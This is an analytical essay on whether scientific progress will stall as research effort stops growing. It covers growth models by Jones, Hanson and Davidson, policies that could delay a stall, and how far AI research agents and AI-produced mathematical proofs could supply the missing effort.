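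Alexander is not very worried about this, because he thinks a 30 per cent fall in the population of educated countries would matter much less than research getting harder. If science were going to run at 10 per cent of its present speed in 2100 anyway, a population 30 per cent smaller would lower that to 7 per cent. He is right about the relative sizes. A ceiling 30 per cent lower brings the limit forward by 8 to 11 years, much less than the difference suggested by the first two rows of the table once uncertainty about the ceiling is included.

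His main reason, however, is that he expects AI, or failing that the genetic engineering of intelligence, to transform the world before 2100. He gives only a 5 to 10 per cent chance that neither will. Anyone who doubts this technological forecast still needs to know what happens to growth once the researcher share stops rising.

### Temporary and lasting sources of growth

With the share fixed, research effort can grow only as fast as the population. Technology then improves at λ/β times the population's growth rate, and the appendix to *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) reaches the same result.

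For the United States, that ratio is about a third, and the population grew by about 1 per cent a year in the period Bloom and his co-authors studied. Population growth alone would therefore have improved technology by about 0.3 per cent a year, while the actual growth in research effort supported about 1.4 per cent. On this rough split, more than three quarters of the progress came from putting a growing share of the country's people and money into research.

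Charles Jones published a fuller breakdown in 2022, for income per person instead of technology alone. American income per person had been growing by about 2 per cent a year. He attributed only about 0.3 points of this to population growth, the one source in his accounting that could continue indefinitely. The rest came from more years of education, a larger share of Americans in work, a larger share of workers doing research, and better use of people whom employers had once excluded from skilled occupations.

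His result means that most of the growth people now regard as normal came from changes that cannot be repeated without limit. It does not mean that growth is about to fall to 0.3 per cent, because a temporary source can last for generations, as the rise in education did. The accounting gives no date for such a fall, because it measures how much each source contributed and not how much of it remains.

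One of these sources, rising education, may already be nearly exhausted. According to the Center for Global Development's *Is The Rate of Global Progress at a Peak?*, American education levels have been roughly flat since the 1990s, with about 85 per cent of young people finishing high school and a third graduating from four-year colleges. In the essay's simple model, population drives technology slowly at first, technology makes education more valuable, and education then speeds up technology while lowering birth rates. Technological progress slows as population peaks and additional education brings less benefit.

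According to the same essay, plenty of talent goes unused. Children from the richest 1 per cent of American families are ten times as likely to become patent holders as children from families with below-median incomes, and fewer than 20 per cent of American patents include even one woman among the inventors. Using that talent could help a good deal, but only once. Even if no researchers were women today, bringing women to equality with men would only double the number of researchers, which would sustain the current pace for another 16 to 21 years.

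It also cites the economist Thomas Philippon, who examined total factor productivity in 23 advanced countries over 129 years and found that it usually grows by constant amounts, not constant percentages. If he is right, the percentage growth rate has been slowly falling all along, as it does for the imaginary team that makes ten discoveries a year. The date in the ceiling calculation would then mark when an existing slowdown gets worse.

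### Hanson's calculation

In *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?*, Robin Hanson assumes that the world finds innovations at a rate proportional to the size of its economy, which avoids the question of how many people can become researchers. He says firms and governments have long tried to do better than this, without much success. If the population shrinks, the economy eventually shrinks too, and innovation slows to almost nothing until birth rates recover, perhaps centuries later.

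He then asks how much innovation a shrinking economy can still produce. Take two economies that start at the same size. One doubles every D years, and the other halves every H years and never recovers. Measured in years of output at the starting size, the growing economy produces this much by year T:

(D / ln 2) × (2^(T/D) − 1)

The shrinking economy produces a finite amount even over an infinite future, because each period of H years adds half as much as the one before:

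H / ln 2

Setting the two equal gives 2^(T/D) = 1 + H/D, and therefore:

T = D × log₂(1 + H/D)

T is the number of years in which the growing economy would produce as much as the shrinking one ever will. If D and H are equal, T equals D. For example, if an economy has been doubling every 24 years and starts halving every 24 years, it has only 24 more years' worth of innovation to come.

Hanson uses the world economy's doubling time since 1980, which is 23.9 years. He takes population as a guide to how fast the economy will shrink, and assumes that growth continues for 30 years before the decline begins. The last column shows what happens if the decline begins in 60 years instead, which is closer to the United Nations' forecast for population:

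| Children per woman | Halving time | Years' worth after the peak | Total, peak in 30 years | Total, peak in 60 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 30 years | 28.0 | 58.0 | 88.0 |
| 1.48 | 60 years | 43.3 | 73.3 | 103.3 |
| 1.68 | 120 years | 61.9 | 91.9 | 121.9 |

A later peak, shown in the last column, adds 30 years to every total and takes two of the three past a century. This suggests that, contrary to what Hanson thinks, corrections to this simple model can push the answer past a century's worth of innovation. The doubling time matters less, since using the 20-year figure since 1961 only lowers the middle estimate from 73 to 70 years.

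The bottom row also contains a small error. His other two rows imply a replacement rate of about 2.1 children per woman. With that replacement rate, a population averaging 1.68 children per woman would halve in about 93 years, not 120, and the total would be 85 years' worth instead of 92.

Hanson translates the middle estimate into 2097, which makes it look like a date, although he warns that these are not literal years. The shrinking world takes far longer to produce that much innovation. With a halving time of 60 years, 28 of the 43 years' worth of innovation after the peak arrive in the first 60 calendar years, and the other 15 are spread over all the centuries that follow. Innovation would start slowing long before 2097 and continue at a low rate long afterwards.

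Hanson assumes that the economy shrinks as fast as the population, which probably makes his estimate too low. A population that halves every 60 years falls by a little over 1 per cent a year, so if output per person were still growing by 1.5 per cent, total output would keep rising for some time after the population peaked. Hanson acknowledges that the economy might shrink more slowly than the population at first. He also points to errors in the other direction, since real growth would slow before the peak instead of stopping suddenly, and a shrinking population has fewer young people, who are more innovative. It isn't clear which errors are larger.

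### How far the methods agree

The ceiling calculation and Hanson's both give dates in the second half of this century, but this is weaker confirmation than it looks, because the slowdown has a different cause in each. In Hanson's formula, a population that stops growing without shrinking causes no pause, since T increases without limit as H does. In the ceiling calculation, a constant population is enough to end the current rate of progress once the researcher share has stopped rising. Birth rates are therefore decisive in Hanson's formula but change the ceiling calculation's date by only a few years.

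They also measure different things. The ceiling calculation gives the latest year in which human researchers alone could sustain the current pace, but does not estimate how much they discover afterwards. Hanson estimates how much they will discover in total before the pause. If science kept its pace until 2085 and then slowed over several centuries, both could be roughly right.

Jones's accounting supports the reasoning behind the ceiling calculation, and Lindsey's argument uses the same data on research effort, so neither is independent evidence for a date. The choice of ceiling is still the weakest part of the calculation, because no theory explains why 1.7 per cent of workers could do research but 5 per cent could not. That choice alone moves the limit by 25 years or more.

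Alexander forecasts trends that nobody understands with Lindy's Law, which doesn't require an estimate of a ceiling. Under this rule, a trend will on average last about as long again as it already has. He applies it to AI, which he says has been improving dramatically for about seven years, and gets a 22 per cent chance that the trend lasts less than another two. That is 2/(7 + 2), so a trend that is already a years old has a t/(a + t) chance of ending within t years. Research effort has been growing quickly since at least 1930, or for 96 years. The formula gives a 34 per cent chance that this growth ends by 2076 and even odds that it lasts until 2122.

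If the number of researchers has to grow by 3.3 per cent a year, science would need about 24 times as many as today to keep its current pace until 2122. That would equal nearly 6 per cent of the present workforce, more than three times the Danish share. A country that now trains a third of its young people to degree level could conceivably manage it.

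## 2021 to 2026: what a stall would look like and what could delay it

If the number of researchers reaches its ceiling and then stays constant, technology keeps improving, but more and more slowly. The idea production function shows how slowly. With λ set to 1, it reads:

g = α × S × A^(−β)

If research effort S is constant, only the level of technology A changes. Each 1 per cent improvement in A lowers the growth rate g by about β per cent, and A improves at the rate g, so g itself falls at the rate β × g:

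dg/dt = −β × g²

This means that 1/g rises by β every year. Starting from a growth rate of g₀:

g(t) = g₀ / (1 + βg₀t)

If g₀ is 1.5 per cent a year and β is 3.1, the denominator after 50 years is 1 + 3.1 × 0.015 × 50, or about 3.3, and growth has fallen to 0.45 per cent a year.

Growth halves in the first 22 years, but the next halving takes 43 years and the one after that 86. The decline slows because research gets harder only as technology improves, so slower progress also slows the rise in difficulty. If growth kept falling by 4.65 per cent a year, as it does at first, it would be about 0.014 per cent after a century. The formula gives 0.27 per cent, nearly 20 times as much.

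With a constant number of researchers, science would slow gradually rather than stop in any one year. In the first decade growth would fall from 1.5 to about 1 per cent. That is smaller than several changes in measured American productivity growth since 1973, and economists would probably argue for years about whether anything had happened. The long-run effect would still be very large. Technology doubles every 46 years at a steady 1.5 per cent, but in this case the first doubling would take 163 years and the second another 1,400.

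### When the population shrinks

A constant number of researchers may be too optimistic, since most forecasters expect the population to peak this century and then fall. The economist Charles Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, worked out what a shrinking population does to the same equation. If research effort falls by a fraction η every year, and λ is still 1, technology follows this path:

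A(t) = A₀ × [1 + (βg₀/η) × (1 − e^(−ηt))]^(1/β)

As t grows, the last term in the square brackets approaches βg₀/η, so technology approaches a fixed level. The table compares a 1 per cent annual decline in the number of researchers with a constant number, using the same g₀ and β as before. Technology starts at 100.

| Years after research effort stops growing | Growth, constant effort | Technology | Growth, effort falling 1% a year | Technology | Technology at a steady 1.5% |
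|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.69% | 128 | 0.58% | 126 | 145 |
| 50 | 0.45% | 147 | 0.32% | 140 | 212 |
| 100 | 0.27% | 175 | 0.14% | 156 | 448 |
| 200 | 0.15% | 212 | 0.04% | 168 | 2,009 |
| Final level | 0 | no limit | 0 | 175 | no limit |

Whether the population is constant or shrinking makes little difference for the first 50 years, but it matters more and more after that. A workforce that shrinks by 1 per cent a year forever does as much research in total as a constant one does in 100 years, because 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² and so on adds up to 100. Its technology therefore levels off at the point the constant workforce reaches after a century.

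Jones starts from growth of 1 per cent a year instead of 1.5, and finds that income per person settles 60 to 90 per cent above its present level. The range comes from two pairs of values that fit the data on research productivity about equally well (λ = 1 with β = 3, and λ = 0.75 with β = 2). He also reports that technology would cover half the distance to its final level in 85 to 133 years. Those figures match a population that shrinks by 0.5 per cent a year. If it shrinks by 1 per cent a year, his formula gives 49 to 73 years.

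He calls this outcome the Empty Planet, and it can happen even if ideas do not get harder to find. In Romer's model, where β is zero, a constant population produces steady growth indefinitely, but if the population shrinks by 1 per cent a year, income levels off at 2.7 times its starting level. So someone who rejects all of Bloom and his co-authors' findings on research productivity still has reason to worry about a shrinking population, though the problem is less urgent.

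Jones rejects some economists' hope that a smaller population would get richer because each person would have more machines and buildings to work with. Capital wears out by 3 to 5 per cent a year or more, Jones argues, while populations shrink by perhaps 1 per cent at most, so people would have to keep replacing it and capital per person would settle at a constant level. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026) reaches a more hopeful result with a model in which productivity and output can outpace a shrinking population if research raises productivity strongly enough. But even flat output outpaces a population that falls by 1 per cent a year, so a stall is still possible under this result.

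### How a society escapes

Jones also asks whether a society would choose to avoid this outcome. In his model, people divide their time between working and raising children. Parents value descendants but ignore the chance that their children will have ideas useful to everybody else. They therefore have fewer children than would be best for society, and a government could in principle correct this by making children cheaper to raise.

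Surprisingly, the correction in the paper can come too late. While technology is still improving, an additional person is valuable to everyone because they may add ideas. After a long population decline, the yearly flow of new ideas is tiny compared with the existing stock, so an additional person adds almost nothing beyond what the parents value. A planner who considers everyone's interests then chooses the same low birth rate as the parents.

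In this model, escaping a stall requires three things. The population has to return to lasting growth, since holding it constant only produces the slow decline in the left half of the table. Additional people must increase income enough to justify the cost of raising them. And the change must come before the decline has gone too far.

The weakest assumption is that the birth rate stays below replacement for centuries. Jones mentions work suggesting that evolution may favour groups with high fertility, for genetic or cultural reasons, such as ultra-Orthodox Israelis, who have had more than seven children per woman in recent decades. If such groups made up 1 per cent of the world's population and grew by 2 per cent a year while everyone else declined by 1 per cent, they would become the majority in about 150 years. Their children would have to stay in the group and keep having large families,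 which is a big condition, but population can decline forever only if no such group persists anywhere. A long dip in population therefore seems more likely than an empty planet, though progress over the next two centuries would be very slow in either case.

### How likely a stall is

Tom Davidson gave rough odds for economic growth this century in a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. He estimated about a 40 per cent chance that world income per person will grow by an average of less than 1.5 per cent a year for the rest of the century, with no significant speed-up. He gave a 25 per cent chance to growth staying in its recent range, and most of the remainder to explosive acceleration driven mainly by AI.

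Davidson's reasoning starts from the difficulty of explaining steady growth. Most theories can produce it only if some parameter has exactly the right value. Romer's model, for example, needs β to be exactly zero. With a constant workforce, a slightly higher β makes the growth rate fall towards zero, and a slightly lower one makes it rise towards infinity. Semi-endogenous theory needs only a steadily growing number of researchers. That number grew steadily in the twentieth century but probably won't in the twenty-first. Davidson gave this theory a probability of about 75 per cent. He then lowered the chance of slow growth without transformative AI to 65 per cent, because more modest AI might still help.

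He also thought it 55 per cent likely that no AI would be able to do everything a top remote worker can do by 2080. Multiplying 0.55 by 0.65 gives 36 per cent, so nearly all of his 40 per cent comes from this case. The 55 per cent now looks too high. Scott Alexander's June 2026 estimate implies only a 25 per cent chance that AI will still be unable to do 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs by 2045. Replacing the 55 per cent with 25 per cent lowers this case's contribution to 16 per cent. The two estimates concern different levels of AI and different dates, so the adjustment is rough, but it shows how much of the forecast depended on AI arriving late.

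Growth below 1.5 per cent is also a loose definition of a stall, because an average of 1.4 per cent would count. On the other hand, Davidson's measure could miss a stall at the technological frontier, because world income can grow for decades while poor countries adopt existing technology, even if nobody invents much.

A 2018 survey of experts that Davidson cites is more optimistic. Their combined forecast for growth in world income per person to 2100 was 2.06 per cent a year, with a standard deviation of 1.12. If the forecast is normally distributed, it implies a 31 per cent chance of an average below 1.5 per cent and an 8 per cent chance of one below 0.5 per cent. The experts rated their own expertise at 6 out of 10. Davidson also cites a semi-endogenous projection from 2017 in which income per person grows by only 0.45 per cent a year to 2100, before any allowance for slower population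 growth. He found that most published long-range projections assume technology will keep improving at a constant rate. If the experts relied on those projections, their optimism is weak evidence about whether research effort will run out.

Income growth did not slow during the twentieth century even though population growth did, which is one objection to the stagnation forecast. Davidson considers this weak evidence because other sources of growth made up the difference. He cites estimates that the rising share of people in research accounts for 58 per cent of American growth since 1950, and better education for another 20 per cent.

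Some unknown mechanism might also hold growth steady. The economist Pietro Peretto proposed a candidate in 2020: research would speed up without limit if people didn't keep founding new companies, which spreads the research more thinly. Davidson doubts this, partly because the number of companies would have to grow faster than the population, while many industries have become more concentrated. He still gives a 20 to 25 per cent chance that some mechanism of this kind exists. That seems about right, because the trend has lasted 150 years without a fully satisfying explanation.

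Physical limits could cause a stall even with plenty of researchers. Vinding notes in *Some reasons not to expect a growth explosion* that electric motors are already about 90 per cent efficient, so their efficiency can rise by at most about 11 per cent. He also cites the physicist Tom Murphy, who calculated that if energy use grew by 2.3 per cent a year, people would have to cover all of the Earth's land with solar panels within 350 years. But most of these limits lie centuries beyond the 2070s, and engineers often get past a limit on one technology by switching to another.

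In his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, the philosopher William MacAskill argues that stagnation would be dangerous as well as disappointing, because civilisation could remain for a long time at a stage where it can destroy itself but not protect itself. By the constant-effort formula, progress that would normally take 46 years takes 163, so the dangerous period would last three and a half times as long. With a shrinking population, it might never end. The argument is strongest if people have already invented the worst weapons. If they have not, a stall would also delay those weapons and give governments more time to prepare.

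### What could postpone it

Anything that increases research effort can postpone the stall. If a change multiplies the effort by F, and the world uses up the gain at the rate n that steady progress requires, the gain lasts for:

ln(F) / n years

A tenfold increase in researchers at 4.3 per cent a year lasts 2.303/0.043, or about 54 years. (With a β of 3.1, growth of 1.5 per cent strictly requires effort to grow by 4.65 per cent a year, which makes it 50 years.)

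Such a gain can happen only once. Under the formula, if all the new researchers started on the same day, technology would improve by 15 per cent a year at first, 2.7 per cent after a decade and 0.6 per cent after 50 years. Technology would end up at a higher level, but its growth would fade as it does without them.

The sizes below are illustrations, mostly near the upper end of what seems possible:

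| Change | Increase in research effort | Extra years at 4.3% | Extra years at 3.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole world reaches Denmark's researcher share | 7-fold | 45 | 59 |
| India alone reaches it, with 1.8 billion people | 2.5-fold | 21 | 28 |
| Research spending rises from 3% to 12% of national product | 4-fold | 32 | 42 |
| Scientists stop spending half their time on grant applications | at most 2-fold | 16 | 21 |
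| Research careers last 50 years instead of 40 | 1.25-fold | 5 | 7 |

The rows overlap, so their years can't be added together. For example, a country that hires four times as many scientists has to spend about four times as much on them, so the extra hiring and spending count as one gain.

China, India and Africa could supply the most researchers, but the 2072 limit already includes them because it assumes that the whole world reaches the Danish share. The first row of the table therefore shows only how the world gets to 2072. China's contribution will probably shrink. At the Danish share, it would have about 11 million researchers with its present population, but 6.5 million if the population falls to 800 million by 2100. Africa's contribution could grow for longer. Every billion people at the Danish share would include 8 million researchers. Added to the 9.5 million the world has now,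 they would sustain the current pace for about 14 years. The limit would come sooner if Africa's universities develop more slowly than its population grows.

Talented people who never get the chance to do research could do more than add to the workforce, because they could raise its quality after its size has reached a ceiling. According to the Center for Global Development, a woman born to poor parents in Mali has a tiny fraction of the chance of innovating at the technological frontier that a man born to rich parents in Silicon Valley has. Within the United States, children from the richest 1 per cent of families are ten times as likely to become inventors with patents as children from the poorer half. Closing that gap would raise the number of inventors less than tenfold, because the average child is already more likely to patent than a child from the poorer half. This one-off gain would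 therefore delay a stall by less than 54 years, and probably by much less, because some of the gap must have causes other than opportunity.

Better education would probably help only once too. For it to make up for a lack of people indefinitely, each generation would have to come out of the same 16 years of school more capable than the last by a constant percentage. Jones knows of no data that show this.

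Governments could also pay for more research. Companies have too little reason to do so because most of the benefit goes to other people. Works in Progress' *Scientific slowdown is not inevitable* (2022) cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that American companies kept only about 2 per cent of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. On the day in November 2020 when Pfizer announced that its Covid vaccine worked, the company's value rose by about $20 billion, and the rest of the stock market gained many times as much. That is a good argument for public money, but spending can rise only so far as a share of national product. If capable people are scarce, some of the money will also go to higher salaries for existing scientists. Spending on instruments and computers avoids this problem for a while.

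The effect of better institutions is the hardest to estimate. According to an essay in Works in Progress, some studies find that applying for grants takes up nearly half of scientists' time. Eliminating grant applications would at most double research time, and only for scientists who depend on grants, which most company researchers do not. Smaller reforms would gain much less. The essay also reports that Microsoft's presence makes software companies in Seattle 8 per cent more productive at innovating. If a housing policy that brought researchers together had the same effect on all research worldwide, it would sustain the current pace for less than two more years.

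The benefit could be larger if institutions have been getting steadily worse, as the essay suggests. It notes that the teaching staff of American universities has grown from 80,000 in the 1930s to more than 1.5 million now, while the industrial laboratories that did much of the most important work in the mid-twentieth century have declined. If stopping this deterioration halved β to about 1.5, growth with constant effort would be 0.7 per cent after 50 years instead of 0.45. This would permanently slow the stall but not prevent it, because growth still falls towards zero for any β above zero. The essay does not show that institutions have declined that much, and it acknowledges that the causes it proposes might not be the real ones.

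Medicine and genetics could make researchers healthier, longer-lived or more intelligent. Ten more working years would raise research effort by a quarter, perhaps less if older scientists do less original work. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how much raising intelligence would help. If it doubled the average researcher's productivity, science could keep its current pace for another 16 years, the same gain as from doubling the number of researchers. It could raise the rate of progress permanently only if each improved generation found ways to improve the next by at least as much, and there is no evidence yet that this would happen. Changes made before birth would take about 30 years to affect research. Davidson lists radical biotechnology among the ways growth could accelerate sharply without advanced AI, and puts the combined probability of all of them, including causes nobody has thought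 of, at about 2 per cent.

Higher fertility is the only change on the list that clearly raises the lasting rate of progress. Once the researcher share is fixed, technology improves at the population's growth rate divided by β:

| Population growth per year | Children per woman | Lasting growth of technology |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.1 | 0 |
| 1% | about 2.8 | 0.3% |
| 2.1%, about the peak of the 1960s | about 3.9 | 0.7% |
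| 4.65% | about 8.5 | 1.5% |

The figures for children assume present death rates and 30 years between generations. To sustain the current rate of progress, women everywhere would need to have more than eight children each, in every generation from now on. *Explosive growth from AI automation* concludes more generally that human biology caps long-run growth, because people can only reproduce so fast.

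A more realistic aim is to bring fertility back to 2.1, which would move the world from the shrinking population in the earlier table to the constant one. After a century, technology would be improving by 0.27 per cent a year instead of 0.14. That gain is worth having, but the higher rate is still less than a fifth of the current one. The benefit would also come slowly, because children born in 2027 will start research careers in about 2055. Until then, some of their parents will spend time raising them that they would otherwise have spent on research.

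## 2023 to 2026: AI begins to supply research effort

More births could not raise research effort before the 2050s, and most reforms would raise it only once. AI could keep raising it, because companies can add computers much faster than countries can add scientists. To maintain the current rate of progress, AI would only have to supply the growth in effort that people no longer provide.

Suppose human research effort levels off in some year and total effort has to keep growing at a rate g. After t years the total must be e^(gt) times the human part, so:

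AI's share of research effort = 1 − e^(−gt)

If g is 4.3 per cent, e^(−gt) is 0.65 after 10 years and 0.12 after 50, so AI would have to supply 35 per cent of research effort after 10 years and 88 per cent after 50.

| Years after human effort levels off | AI's share | AI effort as a multiple of human effort | Yearly growth in AI effort at that point | AI's share if total effort grows 3.3% a year |
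|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 0.5 | 12% | 28% |
| 25 | 66% | 1.9 | 6.5% | 56% |
| 50 | 88% | 7.6 | 4.9% | 81% |
| 100 | 99% | 73 | 4.4% | 96% |

If the number of scientists stopped growing today, at 9.5 million, AI would have to do the work of another 72 million after 50 years. If the number instead grew to 68 million in 2072 and then stopped, AI would have to do the work of 516 million by 2122. The rate at which AI's effort has to grow falls from 12 per cent a year at the end of the first decade to about 5 per cent at the end of the fifth.

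If human research effort shrinks by 1 per cent a year, AI has to supply 41 per cent of all research effort after 10 years and 93 per cent after 50 to keep science at its current pace. If the number of scientists instead keeps growing by 1.6 per cent a year, as it recently did in North America, AI has to supply 24 per cent after 10 years and 74 per cent after 50.

The same shares apply if AI takes over parts of each scientist's job instead of acting as extra scientists. Suppose AI does a fraction f of the work instantly and at no cost. Scientists can then spend all their time on the rest and complete 1/(1 − f) times as many projects. Automating half the work doubles their output, which is enough to keep science at its current pace for 16 years. If AI did nine tenths of the work and people did the hardest tenth, the pace could hold for 54 years. Holding it for a century would leave people with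 little more than 1 per cent of the work.

### The supply of computing power

*From AGI to ASI* describes how fast the supply of artificial research effort might grow. The computing power that a dollar buys has grown about 1.5-fold a year for six decades. Over the last decade, companies have increased their spending on AI hardware about 2.5-fold a year, and better algorithms have cut the computing power needed for a given result by about two-thirds a year. Multiplied together, these trends increase effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) about 11-fold a year, which the paper rounds down to tenfold.

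Research effort that grows by 4.3 per cent a year takes 54 years to grow tenfold.

Spending must soon stop growing at this rate, since another decade of such growth would multiply it about 9,500 times. If spending stayed flat, better hardware and algorithms would still multiply effective compute by 4.5 a year, and better hardware alone would multiply it by 1.5. But both kinds of improvement depend on research. Chip makers increased their research effort 18-fold to keep Moore's law going, so hardware progress would also slow if science stalled.

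More effective compute doesn't necessarily mean more research, since running ten copies of a system that can't do research still produces none. But AI research would need to grow much more slowly than effective compute. A decade after human effort levels off, a tenfold increase in effective compute would have to produce only 13 per cent more AI research each year. If algorithms stopped improving and spending stopped growing, a 50 per cent increase from better hardware would have to produce the same 13 per cent.

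The paper also considers a less favourable case, in which AI's abilities improve only in equal steps although computing power grows exponentially. If AI's research effort then grew by the same amount every year and just met the need after ten years, after 50 years it would provide only about a third of the effort science needed from it by then.

It is still unclear which parts of research AI can do at all, but the cost of computing looks like a smaller obstacle. According to *From AGI to ASI*, the computing cost of a fixed AI task will fall at least fourfold a year if hardware and algorithms keep improving at their recent pace. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years.

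### Research on AI itself

The most detailed figures come from OpenAI, which sells AI, and cover only AI research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026 its coding agents, AI programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every day of human work in its research organisation. Before June, the agents ran for less total time than people worked.

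Taken literally, this would make AI's share 76 per cent, enough to hold the rate for 33 years. But running time is a poor measure of effort, because an agent can spend an hour on a failed attempt or on work another agent has already done. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* (2026) interprets the figure as the amount of work OpenAI hands to agents, not the number of researchers they could replace. If a day of running time is worth a tenth of a researcher's day, AI's share falls to 24 per cent, which would hold the rate for about six years.

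OpenAI itself gives several reasons for caution. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Agents wrote code, fixed technical problems and monitored training runs, but very little of their output was high-level planning. Experiments per researcher reached a record high, but the company also had much more computing power than before. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind all these measures, because the tasks hardest to automate will take up more and more of researchers' time.

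The median researcher's agents used more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, or about $150,000 over a working year of 250 days. Bloom and his co-authors base their measure of research effort on spending, so this money already counts as effort, just as it would if OpenAI had used it to hire more people. If the agents achieve more than those people would have, the difference will appear as a rise in research productivity.

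### Mathematics

Outside AI research itself, AI has advanced furthest in mathematics. In 1946, Paul Erdős posed the problem of how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved a central conjecture about this problem.

In September the company said it had solved a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow and is one of seven problems with a $1 million prize each. According to Toyo Keizai's *研究活動はAIに奪われるのか､それとも加速するのか*, about 10,000 agents worked on it at the same time for 88 hours. Together they ran for about 880,000 hours, as many as one person works in 440 years.

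OpenAI then released 722 manuscripts on 6 October. They cover 372 groups of related results from an evaluation of about 4,000 problems, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). That amounts to reported progress, full or partial, on roughly one problem in eleven. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's paid service. A spokesperson said a single agent with a single instruction had produced nearly all the results.

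Mathematicians have had time to check only some of this work. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of errors less than a day after releasing them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), and revised fourteen others. About 42 per cent of the main results come with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but some of the unchecked proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve, which would make the success rate much easier to interpret.

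Correct results can also be unimportant. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 of the manuscripts in his own field, number theory, and found seven relevant. Only one of the 30 had a Lean proof. If seven in 30 were relevant across the whole release, about 170 manuscripts would interest a specialist. That is a lot for one day, but the estimate extrapolates from one person's taste in one field.

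The best result came in November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about a function that governs how prime numbers are distributed. He had worked on it for about six weeks with Claude, the company's AI model, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). He chose the directions, Claude developed more and more of the arguments, and by the end Claude was far ahead of him. The proof is a Lean library of 17 million lines. One day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct, after dozens of people had compiled the code and several independent programs had checked the logic.

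This shows that AI can contribute to research of the highest difficulty. It is weaker evidence that AI can plan research, since Alpöge chose the problem and steered the search. The October manuscripts may be better evidence of planning. Some of their questions are very specific or go against what experts believed, and several mathematicians doubt that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of them. They suspect that the model posed these questions itself. Infobae reports that OpenAI did not answer when Scientific American asked about this.

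### More results or more progress

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI could slow scientific progress even as scientists produce more. They distinguish production, such as papers and predictions, from progress, which also requires people to understand why something is true. Scientists have limited attention, so if AI multiplies the number of papers, they may take longer to notice good ideas.

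Narayanan and Kapoor compare this with astronomy before Copernicus. Astronomers who put the Earth at the centre could predict the planets fairly well by adding more circles to their model, so they had little reason to give it up. AI could let scientists patch their models like this with very little effort. Narayanan and Kapoor also think that AI companies have commercial reasons to find and fix errors in their products, while scientists who use AI carelessly often publish before anyone notices.

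AI would slow science outright only if it lowered research productivity by a larger percentage than its share of research effort. If AI supplies 35 per cent of the effort, productivity has to be more than 35 per cent lower than it would have been without AI before progress falls below what people would have achieved alone. At a share of 88 per cent, it has to be more than 88 per cent lower. Losses that large are conceivable in a field overwhelmed by false results, but they would be hard to sustain, because companies and funders would have an obvious reason to stop paying for the AI. A smaller loss is much more likely, and it would mean that AI has to supply more effort than the table gives.

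Some of OpenAI's 2026 mathematics papers are hard to learn from. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that one senior mathematician found the paper on a favourite problem of his so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the machine-checked Lean proof for Navier–Stokes does not match the argument in the accompanying paper. Hansen believes that the Lean code does contain a solution, but readers can't learn how it works from the paper.

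The number theorist Dongryul Kim told the Financial Times that OpenAI's proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture had already simplified his work, according to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026). He added that he doesn't know whether anyone understands the proof, and nobody has finished checking it. So a result can help other researchers before it is understood, at least in a subject where they can use existing theorems to prove new ones.

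Some of AI's results this year also appear to contradict conventional wisdom. The model disproved Erdős's conjecture, and in October OpenAI released an apparent disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held belief about how fast computers can solve certain problems. An AI that only repeated its training data would presumably have agreed with the experts.

Understanding matters less to the current rate of progress than to mathematicians, because that rate measures how well technologies work. Doctors can prescribe a drug for decades without knowing how it works. Narayanan and Kapoor's worry becomes serious later, if improvements made without understanding run out and nobody has learned enough to find the next kind of improvement.

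### Reviewers

The volume of new papers is perhaps the easiest bottleneck to measure. If an expert needs a week for each of the 372 groups of results, the October release would take about 15,000 hours to read. That is less than two hours for each of the more than 8,000 mathematicians who signed a statement in September criticising how OpenAI had announced its Navier–Stokes result. Only a few specialists can judge each result, but the profession could cope with even a release ten times larger. With one a thousand times larger, AI would have to do most of the checking.

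Lean already does part of the work of checking proofs, but the proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows that acceptance can take much longer than checking. Volunteers verified the proof in a day. Before awarding its prize, the Clay Mathematics Institute requires proper publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians. Its president, Martin Bridson, says the institute wrote these rules "in a pre-AI era", according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Mathematicians can use the theorem during the wait, but patients cannot use a new medicine while regulators assess it, and those regulators have no equivalent of Lean.

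### Experiments, trials and money

Most of science has to wait for physical processes, such as a crop growing, a cell culture dividing or a patient recovering. *From AGI to ASI* lists among its examples of achievements an AI system that looks for new uses of existing drugs by making its hypotheses compete in a tournament, but somebody still has to test the winning hypotheses.

Slow experiments are a bigger obstacle to speeding science up than to keeping its current pace. Suppose every new drug needs five years of trials. If researchers start 4.3 per cent more trials each year, then five years later they also finish 4.3 per cent more each year. The wait is a serious obstacle to fitting a century of medical progress into a decade, but it doesn't lower the current rate as long as the number of trials keeps growing.

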